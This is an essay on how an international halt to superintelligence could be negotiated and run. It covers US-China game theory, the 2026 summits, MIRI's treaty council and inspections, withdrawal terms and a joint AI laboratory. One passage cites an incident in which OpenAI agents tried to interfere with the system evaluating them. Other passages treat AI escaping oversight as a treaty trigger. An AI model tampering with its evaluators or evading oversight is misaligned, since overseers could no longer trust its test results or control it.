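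Middle powers also have less confrontational options. Chatham House describes one in which a country commits fully to a single superpower's AI in exchange for security, lower costs and guaranteed access. This is close to the Vassal's Wager, but on better terms. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers bargain for access to leading models, keep up their factories and nuclear deterrents, and then try to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to crush them. Both options accept that someone will build superintelligence, so they do nothing to make a halt more likely.

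Supporters of multi-sovereign deterrence, in which several states each have the power to stop a dangerous project, would first use the supply chain for bargaining. A coalition could begin with just Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, or with Europe's largest economies, and later admit countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea. By combining their positions in the supply chain, its members could bargain for access to the best models and press developers to make them safer. They might also mediate between Washington and Beijing, since each distrusts them less than it distrusts the other. Such a group would benefit its members even if no halt followed, so it would be easier to start than a sanctions coalition. But as its members gained better access to American AI, they might become less willing to see American companies stop.

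The United States and China have the leading laboratories but need other countries' factories. The middle powers have many of those factories but no way to make the laboratories stop quickly. A coalition led by the United States and China seems much more likely to produce a lasting halt than one led by middle powers, provided the two countries can agree at all.

In the meantime, middle powers could make a less demanding promise to refuse to host work that another country has banned. If Britain, France, Japan and the Gulf states agreed that no company could use their data centres to exceed its home country's training cap, a laboratory leaving the United States would have far fewer places to go. This wouldn't slow China or stop American companies before a ban existed, so it would give Washington little reason to retaliate. The hosts would lose some investment, and the Gulf states, which have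 spent heavily to attract AI companies, would probably be the hardest to persuade.

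## Can the United States and China reach the deal the plans need?

All four plans eventually need the United States and China to agree, whether they start with that agreement or with national laws. A halt in one country alone would delay superintelligence only for a limited time.

### Why it has to be these two

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in building advanced models, but they are less evenly matched in computing power. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American technology controls, estimates that in 2027 the United States will have six or seven times as much computing power as Chinese firms can get from all sources.

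A gap of that size slows China down, but the plans would still need its consent. If each country put all its computing power into a single training run, a run that took the United States two months would take China about a year. Even on Scher and colleagues' lowest estimate, a run on the chips smuggled into China could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit within hours.

A chip embargo is also least likely to restrain China for long, because China is building its own chip industry. If it stayed outside a halt, it could eventually sell chips to any country the coalition cut off. If it joined, few other countries could safely ignore a joint request or get enough chips to catch up.

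### A two-player example

Suppose the United States and China can each either halt or race. Each government scores the outcome 100 if it builds superintelligence first and controls it, 20 if its rival does, 60 if both countries halt, and 0 if superintelligence escapes control, whoever built it. If both race, each has an even chance of building it first, so each averages 60 before accounting for the risk that superintelligence escapes control.

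We can account for the risk of losing control by multiplying every score that involves superintelligence by the chance that it stays under control. If the risk is 10%, for example, the score for racing alone falls from 100 to 90 (0.9 × 100).

| Risk that superintelligence escapes control | A country's choice | Its score if the rival halts | Its score if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Halt | 60 | 18 |
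| 10% | Race | 90 | 54 |
| 50% | Halt | 60 | 10 |
| 50% | Race | 50 | 30 |
| 90% | Halt | 60 | 2 |
| 90% | Race | 10 | 6 |

At 10%, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 54, although a joint halt would have given them 60.

At a risk of 50%, a country does better to halt (60) than to race (50) if its rival halts, but better to race (30) than to halt (10) if its rival races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side is willing to halt if it is sure the other will too. The change happens at a risk of 40%, where racing alone is worth as much as a joint halt.

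The higher a government thinks the risk is, the less confidence it needs that its rival will halt too. At a 50% risk, halting is the better choice only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to halt. At 90%, a likelihood of about 7% is enough. But both governments have to be afraid, because if one puts the risk at 90% and the other at 10%, the second will race whatever the first does, and the first does slightly better by racing too.

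Verification can partly replace fear as a deterrent to cheating. Suppose the risk is again 10%, and that if inspectors catch a secret project, the agreement collapses and both countries race openly, for a score of 54 each. A country then gains by cheating unless inspectors catch more than five in six secret projects. If sanctions also lower the cheater's score by 24 points, catching a little over half is enough to deter cheating.

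The scores are arbitrary, and different scores would change all these thresholds. The example also assumes that two racing countries are no more dangerous than one, although a close race would probably make both less careful. Even so, if the risk were 50% with one country racing, its rival would still join in unless doing so raised the risk above 83%.

### Would China accept second place?

The AI Futures Project expects China to accept a deal because it is behind, and an enforced tie is better than losing. The example supports this. If China would win only one race in five and the risk is 10%, a race is worth about 32 to China and 76 to the United States. A joint halt is still worth 60 to each, so China would gain a lot from it and the United States would lose. The American government would prefer to stop only if it put the risk at about 29% or more.

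But a halt could leave China in second place for decades rather than tied with the United States, because American companies would keep their better models and much larger stock of chips. If Beijing scored that outcome at 30 instead of 60, it would prefer a race, worth 32. *AI 2040* has an advantage over the stricter plans here because its ceiling rises by the same amount for both countries and China would have time to reach it. Washington would presumably like it less for the same reason.

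Chinese suspicion of American motives is easy to find. When American laboratory heads called for a slowdown in September 2026, many in China saw it as another attempt to protect the American lead, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a Townhall column in favour of a deal, recounts a conversation in Beijing about how the United States and the Soviet Union came to cooperate on nuclear weapons, in which the Chinese participant replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

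Beijing may also not expect superintelligence. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in anything far beyond it, even though their leaders talk openly about self-improving AI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". If Beijing takes its view of AI from these companies, it would see a halt mainly as an economic sacrifice.

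In mid-November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay that treated the danger much more seriously. As jacquesthibs reports, it warned that an "intelligence explosion" might produce AI whose aims conflict with human expectations, which could endanger humanity's existence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk. The essay doesn't call for slowing down, though, and some readers think it gives only the journal's own view. It makes it somewhat more likely that senior officials will discuss the risk seriously, but it is weak evidence that they would give anything up to reduce it.

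### Threatening to throttle Chinese AI

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) accept that China will refuse any pact that leaves it permanently second. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to encourage a mutual deal by threatening to throttle Chinese AI. The obvious way to do this is to restrict China's supply of chips and computing power, which China could avoid by agreeing to slow down together with the United States.

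In the example, the threat makes racing less attractive rather than making the halt more attractive. If throttling cut China's chance of winning from one in five to one in twenty, a race would be worth only about 22 to China. Even permanent second place, worth 30, would then be better.

How much pressure the United States can apply depends on Chinese chip factories, which it doesn't control. Rhodium Group compares a lenient American policy with strict enforcement, which would stop smuggling, prevent Chinese firms from renting American chips remotely, and end sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. If China's own chip production grows slowly, the American advantage in 2030 is fivefold under the lenient policy and seventeenfold under the strict one. If production grows quickly, the advantage is threefold or fivefold, respectively. American pressure could therefore be very powerful or fairly weak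 by 2030, and Beijing has a strong incentive to weaken it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it wanted to build up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent thinks that industry is many years behind.

China can also retaliate. In 2025 it responded to American pressure by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors, magnets and weapons. The two countries then settled for a truce. Rhodium Group thinks fear of more retaliation is one reason Washington probably won't commit fully to strict controls.

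A more basic objection is that a threat works only if the other side believes giving in will end the pressure. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022 without offering to lift the restrictions in return for a halt, and many supporters of the restrictions want to keep them whatever China does. Chinese negotiators could reasonably expect the restrictions to stay even if China accepted a halt. For throttling to serve as leverage, the president would have to say exactly what China must do and what it would get in return, and Congress would have to agree.

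### A pact that needs no trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes an agreement much narrower than a halt. It would cover only AI that copies itself, escapes oversight, speeds up the creation of its own successors or helps someone cause a biological or cyber catastrophe, because neither government gains from such AI. It would leave out censorship, surveillance and military AI, where the two governments are unlikely to change their positions.

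The two sides would agree in advance on early warning signs instead of negotiating a speed limit. Wagman's examples include fast growth in how much AI research AI does by itself, cleverer attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. If the signs showed that AI was approaching a dangerous capability faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development before it got there. Wagman concedes that perfect verification is impossible. Cheating only has to be detectable enough, and have serious enough consequences, that complying is the better choice.

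A conditional agreement is clever because the parties don't have to agree about the danger beforehand. An official who thinks the warning signs will never appear gives up little by promising to stop if they do.

However, some of them may already have appeared. Wagman's essay cites faster AI-assisted AI research and an incident in which OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. If negotiators set the triggers at today's level, both countries would have to pause immediately, which neither wants. If they set the triggers higher, they would have to guess how much further AI can safely go, which Scher and colleagues say nobody can predict reliably.

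Many of the signs would also appear first inside a laboratory. Foreign inspectors can count chips without much help, but test results come from the company that stands to lose most from a bad result. Amodei has proposed putting independent evaluators inside companies. Wagman thinks they would help, but points out that they don't tell the American or Chinese government what the other country's laboratories are doing.

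It is also unclear who would punish cheating. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. Countries that ignore those rules can find it harder and more expensive to deal with foreign banks, and most can't afford that. The United States and China are too important financially for other countries to pressure them this way, so each would have to punish the other and accept damage to its own economy. This pact still looks easier to reach than any of the four plans, and it could lead to one of them if the triggers were strict.

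### What the governments did in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi had met three times by early December, with a fourth meeting due in the middle of the month. They had one earlier agreement to build on, which Xi and President Biden made in Lima in November 2024, that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026).

| Meeting | What came out of it on AI | What it left open |
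|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | AI joined the wider strategic talks | Chip controls, and whether any limits on AI were up for discussion |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November | By American accounts, human involvement in major military decisions and "joint guardrails" | What the guardrails are |
| Miami, December | Not yet held | |

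The September summit produced the most definite results. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the incident channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the two sides also expected to exchange good practices for pre-release testing of advanced models. Two days before that meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

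The name "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" is misleading, because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. The White House said both countries had agreed to use the term. Beijing said it "respects" the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Neither government has proposed banning superintelligence in the sense that the halt plans use the word.

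In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep it always under human control. Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, the official Chinese account edited by Xiong (2026) for the Guangming Daily's website, reports both remarks. It doesn't mention the agreement on military AI that Bessent announced the day after the meeting. Bessent said the agreement meant that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The same day, Trump said the two leaders had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". The military AI agreement would go well beyond the one in Lima if both sides mean it, but so far only American officials have described it in any detail.

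The American government also tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting. The new rule stops Chinese developers from renting American chips in overseas data centres, and Rhodium Group calls it the biggest such move of Trump's second term. The rule might give Washington more leverage in later talks, but it also gives Beijing another reason to think that the United States wants to stay ahead more than it wants both countries to be safe.

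The results are a rough start on the first two of MIRI's stages. The statement on military decisions resembles the joint renunciation of dangerous uses, and the incident channel resembles the secure contacts between senior officials. The governments haven't agreed to count chips, warn each other before large training runs or exchange reports on their most capable systems, and nothing they have announced would make any company train a smaller model.

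### Opponents in Washington

Trump has been the most important opponent of a slowdown. Two days after the September summit, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI to climate change and other supposed hoaxes. He also refused to combine efforts with China, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports both remarks). The leader in the example above behaves the same way when it thinks the risk is low. Trump's remarks also make assurance harder, because a Chinese official who believes them would expect the United States to race as soon as it could get away with it.

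Trump's later talk of joint guardrails could be a real change, but it came only a day after he spoke against global AI rules at the same gathering in Shenzhen. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took a similar position in September, supporting talks with China but saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). An inspection agency with power over American data centres would surely be the kind of global governance he opposed.

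Others object that Beijing wouldn't keep its word. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, by a former State Department expert on arms control with Russia, supports talks but sees little willingness in China to make and honour strong safety commitments. It acknowledges, though, that the Chinese government has long wanted a dialogue on AI safety. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) suggests that Beijing might value talks even without a deal, as a way to head off new American tariffs and export controls. The possibility of cheating is a better argument for inspections than against a deal, since the United States could still resume development if inspectors found a secret project.

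Businesses that sell to China have a different objection. Rhodium Group describes a camp, long led by the former Nvidia chief Jensen Huang, that sees self-improving AI as another step in ordinary progress and would rather keep Chinese firms dependent on American chips. Many on the other side, including Anthropic, think the United States can safely slow down only if controls slow China at the same time. Neither camp is asking for the deal in the halt plans, in which both countries stop on equal terms.

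### What commentators expect

Forecasts made around the September summit were modest. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The outcome roughly matched that forecast. The Center for American Progress (2026), in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, wanted the two governments to go further and discuss the pace of AI development in their dialogue. Researchers at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

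A binding limit on training within the next year looks unlikely. Trump doesn't want one, Xi hasn't asked for one, and the two countries haven't begun the chip counts that would make one credible. Beliefs could change faster than equipment, because a serious accident that both governments could examine might raise their estimates of the risk at the same time. *AI 2040* assumes this will happen. The incident channel could help if officials used it honestly. A smaller sign of progress would be an agreement in Miami to define an incident or to give notice of the largest training runs. Either would require little of either government, and notice of training runs would complete one more step of MIRI's second stage.

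## What institutions would the treaty create?

A deal between the United States and China would need institutions to run it, update its limits and decide whether a country had cheated. Under the MIRI agreement, a Coalition Technical Body of specialists would do the daily work and an Executive Council of governments would make the important decisions. The Council would start with only the United States and China as members and could act only when both agreed. Other proposals would give more countries a vote or set up a separate court.

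### The Council and the technical body

The Council would set policy, adopt the budget, approve surprise inspections and appoint the Director-General, who would head the technical body. Scher and colleagues propose a four-year term for the Director-General. The Council could renew the term once, and could end it early only if both founders agree.

The technical body would start with seven divisions. One would track chips from the factory onward, and another would check what their owners use them for. A research division would sort AI research into work that members must ban and work they only have to monitor. An information division would collect members' declarations, intelligence and whistleblowers' reports. The other three would test models, manage the money and handle legal questions.

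The Council's decisions need both founders' approval, while the technical body's decisions stand unless either founder objects. So if one founding government is too busy with an election to respond, the technical body can still update a definition, but nobody can order a surprise inspection.

If waiting for either government to respond would be a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the training limits, the size at which clusters need monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

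Members can normally train models below 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. If a researcher published a training method ten times as efficient as the old ones, the Director-General might cut that threshold to 10²¹ FLOP the same day. If the United States or China objected, the old threshold would return a month later, and anyone could then use the new method to train models in private that would once have taken 10²³ FLOP. It is unclear whether either founder could use its ordinary veto to cancel the cut on the first day. Negotiators would need to rule this out, since otherwise either government could block the emergency power whenever it was used.

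Only Council members would pay into the regular budget. At first the United States and China would cover all of it, though other members would pay for their own national agencies. The amount is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the International Atomic Energy Agency's regular budget is around half a billion dollars a year, roughly a thousandth of what the largest American technology companies spend on capital projects. But the founders must agree on each budget, so either could hold up the whole agency by refusing.

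### A suspected secret cluster

Suppose Japan learns that a warehouse in another member country contains 2,000 undeclared H100s. The case would go through four steps:

1. **Inquiry.** Japan writes to the other government and tells the Council and the Director-General. The other government must acknowledge the letter within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. **Referral.** If the explanation doesn't satisfy Japan, it asks the Council for help. The Council can request documents, hold closed technical sessions or approve a "challenge inspection" of the warehouse.
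3. **Inspection.** The other government has 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, officials may watch it and search any people or vehicles that leave. Both governments must have approved the inspectors, whose names come from lists that the technical body prepares in advance. The inspectors tell the Council only what bears on the agreement.
4. **Finding.** If the Council decides that the country broke the agreement, it can impose extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which can go as far as military force.

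This is fast by diplomatic standards. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the first reply. But 2,000 H100s at full speed could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the agreement's limit, in about six days. The inquiry and the wait for access can take up to six days in total, not counting the Council's discussions, so the owners could finish the model and copy it elsewhere before inspectors arrived. Scher and colleagues accept that even five days may be too long.

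Any member with credible information can skip the letter and request a challenge inspection. It usually should if it suspects a secret cluster, because a letter gives the suspect several days to empty the building. The letter is better suited to innocent-looking problems, such as a chip register that doesn't match a manufacturer's sales records.

### When the suspect is a founder

If the warehouse is in China, the procedure may stop at the second step. A challenge inspection and a finding that China broke the rules both need the consent of the whole Council, which includes China. The draft does not require an accused member to abstain. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

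Scher and colleagues rely on other means to catch a founder that cheats. The United States and China would each verify compliance with their own intelligence agencies, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned. A refusal to admit inspectors would also be grounds for suspicion. But a government might refuse for an innocent reason, such as protecting military secrets, and the other would then have to choose between staying in the agreement despite its suspicions and abandoning it.

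A better rule would let each founder demand a fixed number of inspections in the other's territory without a vote. The New START nuclear treaty did this, allowing each side up to eighteen a year. The MIRI draft already limits challenge inspections to twenty a year in any one country, so neither founder would face unlimited inspections.

Deadlock does less harm elsewhere in the system. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site, so if the two governments stopped cooperating, nobody could legally start one. Scher and colleagues also see the consensus rule as a protection, because neither government can relax the limits alone when its companies complain.

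The founders might have only days to settle a dispute about a secret cluster, but they would probably have years to settle one about tightening the limits. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, then after seven years an unmonitored run of 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, the estimated amount used to train GPT-4. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow that trend.

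### Changing the agreement

The technical body can revise definitions and methods, but changing the purpose of an article or the powers of the Council requires an amendment. The Council must send every member its proposed amendment and an explanation. The amendment then takes effect as soon as the Council's own members agree. Other governments can recommend amendments through the Director-General, but the Council can ignore their recommendations.

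Every three years, the Council must invite all members to a conference to review how the agreement is working. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has similar conferences every five years, and Scher and colleagues think AI may eventually need them more than once every three years. The conference can put pressure on the founders but can't amend the agreement.

This arrangement makes the agreement easy to update, perhaps so easy that no country would ratify it. In many countries, parliament has to approve new treaty obligations, but here two foreign governments could add obligations without its approval. The US Senate might also object, since a president's representative on the Council could agree to an amendment the Senate had never seen.

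### Could anyone enforce the withdrawal terms?

The agreement has no end date. A member may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, and nobody can overrule that judgement. It must give twelve months' notice, compared with ninety days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and surrender or disable its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment during that period. After it leaves, other countries may still take protective action if it tries to build superintelligence.

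The coalition could probably hold a small country to these terms, since it would control the supply of replacement chips. Making a founder comply would be much harder. If China gave notice and kept its chips, it could exceed the training limit in under three hours with a cluster of 100,000 H100s, so the year's notice would protect the United States only if China chose to respect it.

Scher and colleagues cite an awkward precedent themselves. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and carried on with its nuclear programme despite Security Council sanctions. They suggest three stronger measures that negotiators could add:

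- American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's clusters.
- Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence.
- Members could put their main data centres in third countries, which would seize or destroy them if the owner left.

Renewable licences look like the safest of these. A kill switch that permanently disables a rival's data centres would be tempting to use in any crisis, and a hacker might find it first. If a government withheld licences during a dispute, the chips would stop, and the governments could restart them after settling it. But licences require new hardware, and each founder would have to accept that the other could interrupt services its economy relies on. Without some measure of this kind, the surrender rule mainly binds countries too weak to ignore it.

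### Other designs

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares much of its text with the MIRI draft but spreads power far more widely. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency, in which every member would have a vote at a yearly conference. The conference would elect ten of the fifteen members of an executive council, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other seats. No country would have a veto, so with all fifteen present, eight countries could send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre over that government's objection.

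Two years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed much less institutional structure. Members would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, regulate those above 10²¹, and promise to negotiate in good faith to create an agency. They would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, and would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, which millions of people were already using, whereas the MIRI agreement lets people keep existing models.

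| | MIRI agreement | Superintelligence agency | 2023 compute-cap treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | The United States and China, until they admit others to the Council | All members at the conference, and fifteen on the council | The draft has no voting rules |
| Who can veto | Each Council member | Nobody | Any permanent member, once a case reaches the Security Council |
| Who pays | Council members | All members, on a scale based on UN dues | A question for later talks |
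| How an inspection starts | Both founders agree | A majority of the council agrees | A question for later talks |

Under the UN's scale, the United States and China would together pay about 42% of the agency's costs and hold two of its fifteen votes. The notes in If Anyone Builds It acknowledge that a central agency needs more trust between members, and suggest a narrow deal between the United States and China as an alternative.

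Miotti's draft compute-cap treaty would be easy to start because it settles so little. It would take effect sixty days after any two countries had ratified it. Members would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and any member could leave on six months' notice and keep all its chips. The draft could have been a useful first declaration in 2023, but it would have left nearly all the hard bargaining for later.

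The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, also proposes a treaty built in steps. Countries would agree on general aims first and add binding protocols later, as they did to protect the ozone layer in 1985 and 1987. One protocol could sort AI into four levels of risk. Developers could build low-risk AI freely, but would need a licence under common safety standards for riskier systems. Only an international laboratory could build very risky systems, and nobody could build AI that threatened humanity until adequate safety measures existed.

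The protocol could set up a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, and a body to settle disputes. This structure separates scientific advice from politics more clearly than MIRI's design does. However, the process might be slow, since governments would have to negotiate twice before anything became illegal.

*A Narrow Path* proposes that Phase 1 create an international safety commission to oversee the common rules, a tribunal to judge disputes about them, and a joint laboratory called GUARD. The separate tribunal fixes an obvious fault in MIRI's design, in which the same two governments make policy, approve inspections and judge violations. A neutral judge could be very valuable to smaller countries.

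A tribunal would do less to restrain the founders. When the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States in 1986 for supporting rebels in Nicaragua, Washington vetoed a Security Council resolution asking it to comply. China rejected a 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. The tribunal could still publish its findings, which would make it easier for other countries to justify sanctions.

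Two other proposals would spread the power to stop dangerous AI more widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would let a network of AI safety institutes pause dangerous development. Several countries already have such institutes, so the network could start quickly, but the institutes belong to governments that may not want their own companies to stop. *AGI Governance through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* would create a strong central organisation to control computing power and also let every participating country halt dangerous AI anywhere. That would end the problem of two vetoes over enforcement, but it would also let any member shut down harmless work in another.

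### Can two countries rule for everyone?

Countries outside the Council would join the MIRI coalition on very unequal terms. A hospital in Kenya that wanted to train a medium-sized medical model might need signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector, unless the technical body had granted an exemption. Under the related draft, if the agency did not respond within thirty days, that would normally count as approval. *Who Watches the Watchers*, written from a part of the world with little say over AI, objects that institutions for a shared danger "cannot belong to two countries".

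Scher and colleagues reply that the Council reflects who already holds power over AI, and that an agreement with few decision-makers can respond quickly. They leave open which countries might join the Council later. In the meantime, the founders could invite other governments to take part in its debates and see sensitive information.

Adding members would make the Council more legitimate but less able to act, because each new member would have a veto. Suppose each government independently supports a sensible proposal nine times out of ten. A council of two would pass 81% of such proposals, a council of five 59%, and a council of fifteen only 21%. Real governments influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative. But a much larger Council would need a different voting rule, such as a majority that includes both founders.

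The founders may want different kinds of institution. Völkerrechtsblog notes that China formally proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025, and argues that it should be built on a treaty, with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. China would find it awkward to promote a global organisation and then sit on a two-member council. The White House's dislike of global governance suggests it would prefer a small body in which it keeps a veto.

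Chatham House expects that lasting rules for AI may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating. A two-country council would then have an advantage, because its founders could set it up without waiting for a world conference. But privileges granted in an emergency tend to last. The five countries that received permanent seats on the UN Security Council in 1945 still hold them. An agreement written in a hurry should therefore set out when the Council will admit more countries and how it will vote afterwards, while other countries can still bargain over whether to join.

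### Abuse by authoritarian governments

The agreement would require governments to locate large chip clusters, monitor their use and track researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could misuse these powers. They reply that the current path is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They also point out that the United States already carries out extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral controls and transparency.

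This is more convincing to people who think superintelligence is close, because they would see more monitoring of a few thousand specialists as a small sacrifice. People who think it is far away would see a definite loss of privacy in return for protection against something that may never happen.

The safeguards for researchers and whistleblowers would be weakest where people need them most. A researcher's own government can sit in on interviews with foreign inspectors to prevent misconduct, but in a police state its presence would also keep the researcher from speaking freely. Members must not punish whistleblowers and must offer them asylum, though asylum would help only those who had already left their country. The Council judges complaints about mistreatment, so if China or the United States jailed an engineer for reporting a secret cluster, that government could veto the finding.

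Scher and colleagues have a better argument for their restrictions on research, which would otherwise be the most illiberal part of the plan. Clusters of up to 16 H100s can stay unmonitored, and MIRI estimates that one H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most consumer computers. If training kept getting three times more efficient each year, a single H100 could do the work of 16 today in about two and a half years, and a home computer could in roughly four. Governments would then have to monitor people's homes or give up enforcing the limits. Restricting what several thousand researchers may work on could avoid that choice, but it protects everyone else's privacy only while the restrictions hold.

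## Should one international laboratory be the only route to advanced AI?

The MIRI agreement would stop everyone from training models above 10²⁴ FLOP. In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed the same limit for everyone except a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* keeps the idea of a joint laboratory, which it calls GUARD (Global Unit for AI Research and Development).

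### How the laboratory would work

Any country could join MAGIC. Members would make cloud companies on their territory refuse oversized training runs, and would stop selling AI chips to countries that stayed out. In return, they would share the benefits of MAGIC's research, though not all of them would see the research. MAGIC would choose its scientists for expertise and trustworthiness, and would seek a mix of nationalities as far as security allowed.

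The scientists would work in separate teams, on computers not connected to the internet, while security staff monitored their private lives. Anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison, and anyone who left couldn't work on similar AI elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host such as Singapore, which is on good terms with both the United States and China.

MAGIC's researchers would begin with the largest existing models (GPT-4, when the paper came out) rather than train a larger one, and look for designs that perform as well but have clear, predictable limits. If they could prove such a design safe, they would make it slightly more capable and repeat the process. Otherwise they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

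The first products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold. Copying a discovery costs almost nothing, so MAGIC could give it to every member. Profits from general-purpose AI would be harder to share, and Hausenloy and colleagues leave the formula open. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes one modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. It reserves a tenth of the project's equity for all countries that agree to stop training frontier models, split half equally and half by population. If 190 countries qualified and the project paid out a trillion dollars a year, a country with 1% of the world's people would get about $760 million, or roughly $9 a person. China has an AI industry to give up, so that wouldn't satisfy it, though it might satisfy a country without one.

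In *Taking control*, Miotti also proposed that MAGIC enforce the cap, oversee large projects below it and run a "kill switch", with regular drills to measure how long it takes to stop a training run or withdraw a model. The only legal developer of advanced AI would then also be the regulator. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up after critics complained that it was too lenient. *A Narrow Path* avoids this mistake by putting a separate commission in charge of the rules.

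### The case for a monopoly

Companies often say they would like to slow down but can't, because a rival would overtake them. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a single project would have no rival and could spend as long on safety as its members thought necessary. It could also bring the best safety researchers together, and countries that gave up their own projects would have some say in what replaced them.

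Another argument is that no halt will last. If a reckless group is bound to build superintelligence eventually, it would be better for a carefully chosen team to build it first. *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (David Wood, 2024) sets out this argument, although Wood would prefer to start with a pause for everyone.

Whether this is right depends on how risky the alternatives are. Suppose a halt has a 40% chance of collapsing before anyone solves alignment, and the race that follows has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The halt then carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. A laboratory would be safer only if the combined risk from its own work and from a collapse of its moratorium on everyone else were below 20%. Wood thinks a pause could last much longer than people expect, because narrow AI could improve monitoring and because fear of superintelligence would grow.

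### Objections and replies

If MAGIC's scientists all made the same mistake, no other laboratory would be working on a different approach. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, although this would be somewhat less secure.

However, one laboratory carries less risk of an accident than several. Suppose each attempt to build superintelligence has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 41%. The criticism that MAGIC is a single point of failure therefore applies only if the alternative is a halt, in which nobody makes an attempt.

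**Concentrated power.** Whoever controlled the laboratory might eventually control superintelligence. Finke points out that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single member state, so governments might never agree to create it. The usual reply is that broad membership would keep any one country from taking over. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that an international project would raise fewer doubts about legitimacy, especially if its members were democratically accountable and came from every region. But requiring democratic accountability would exclude China, which would have to be a member for the project to end the race.

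Forethought proposes a project founded by democracies, namely the United States and eight of its allies. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, though the most important decisions would need wider support. Forethought accepts that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. But its design includes good protections against the host country. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, every founder would have access to the kill switches, and nobody could decrypt the model weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

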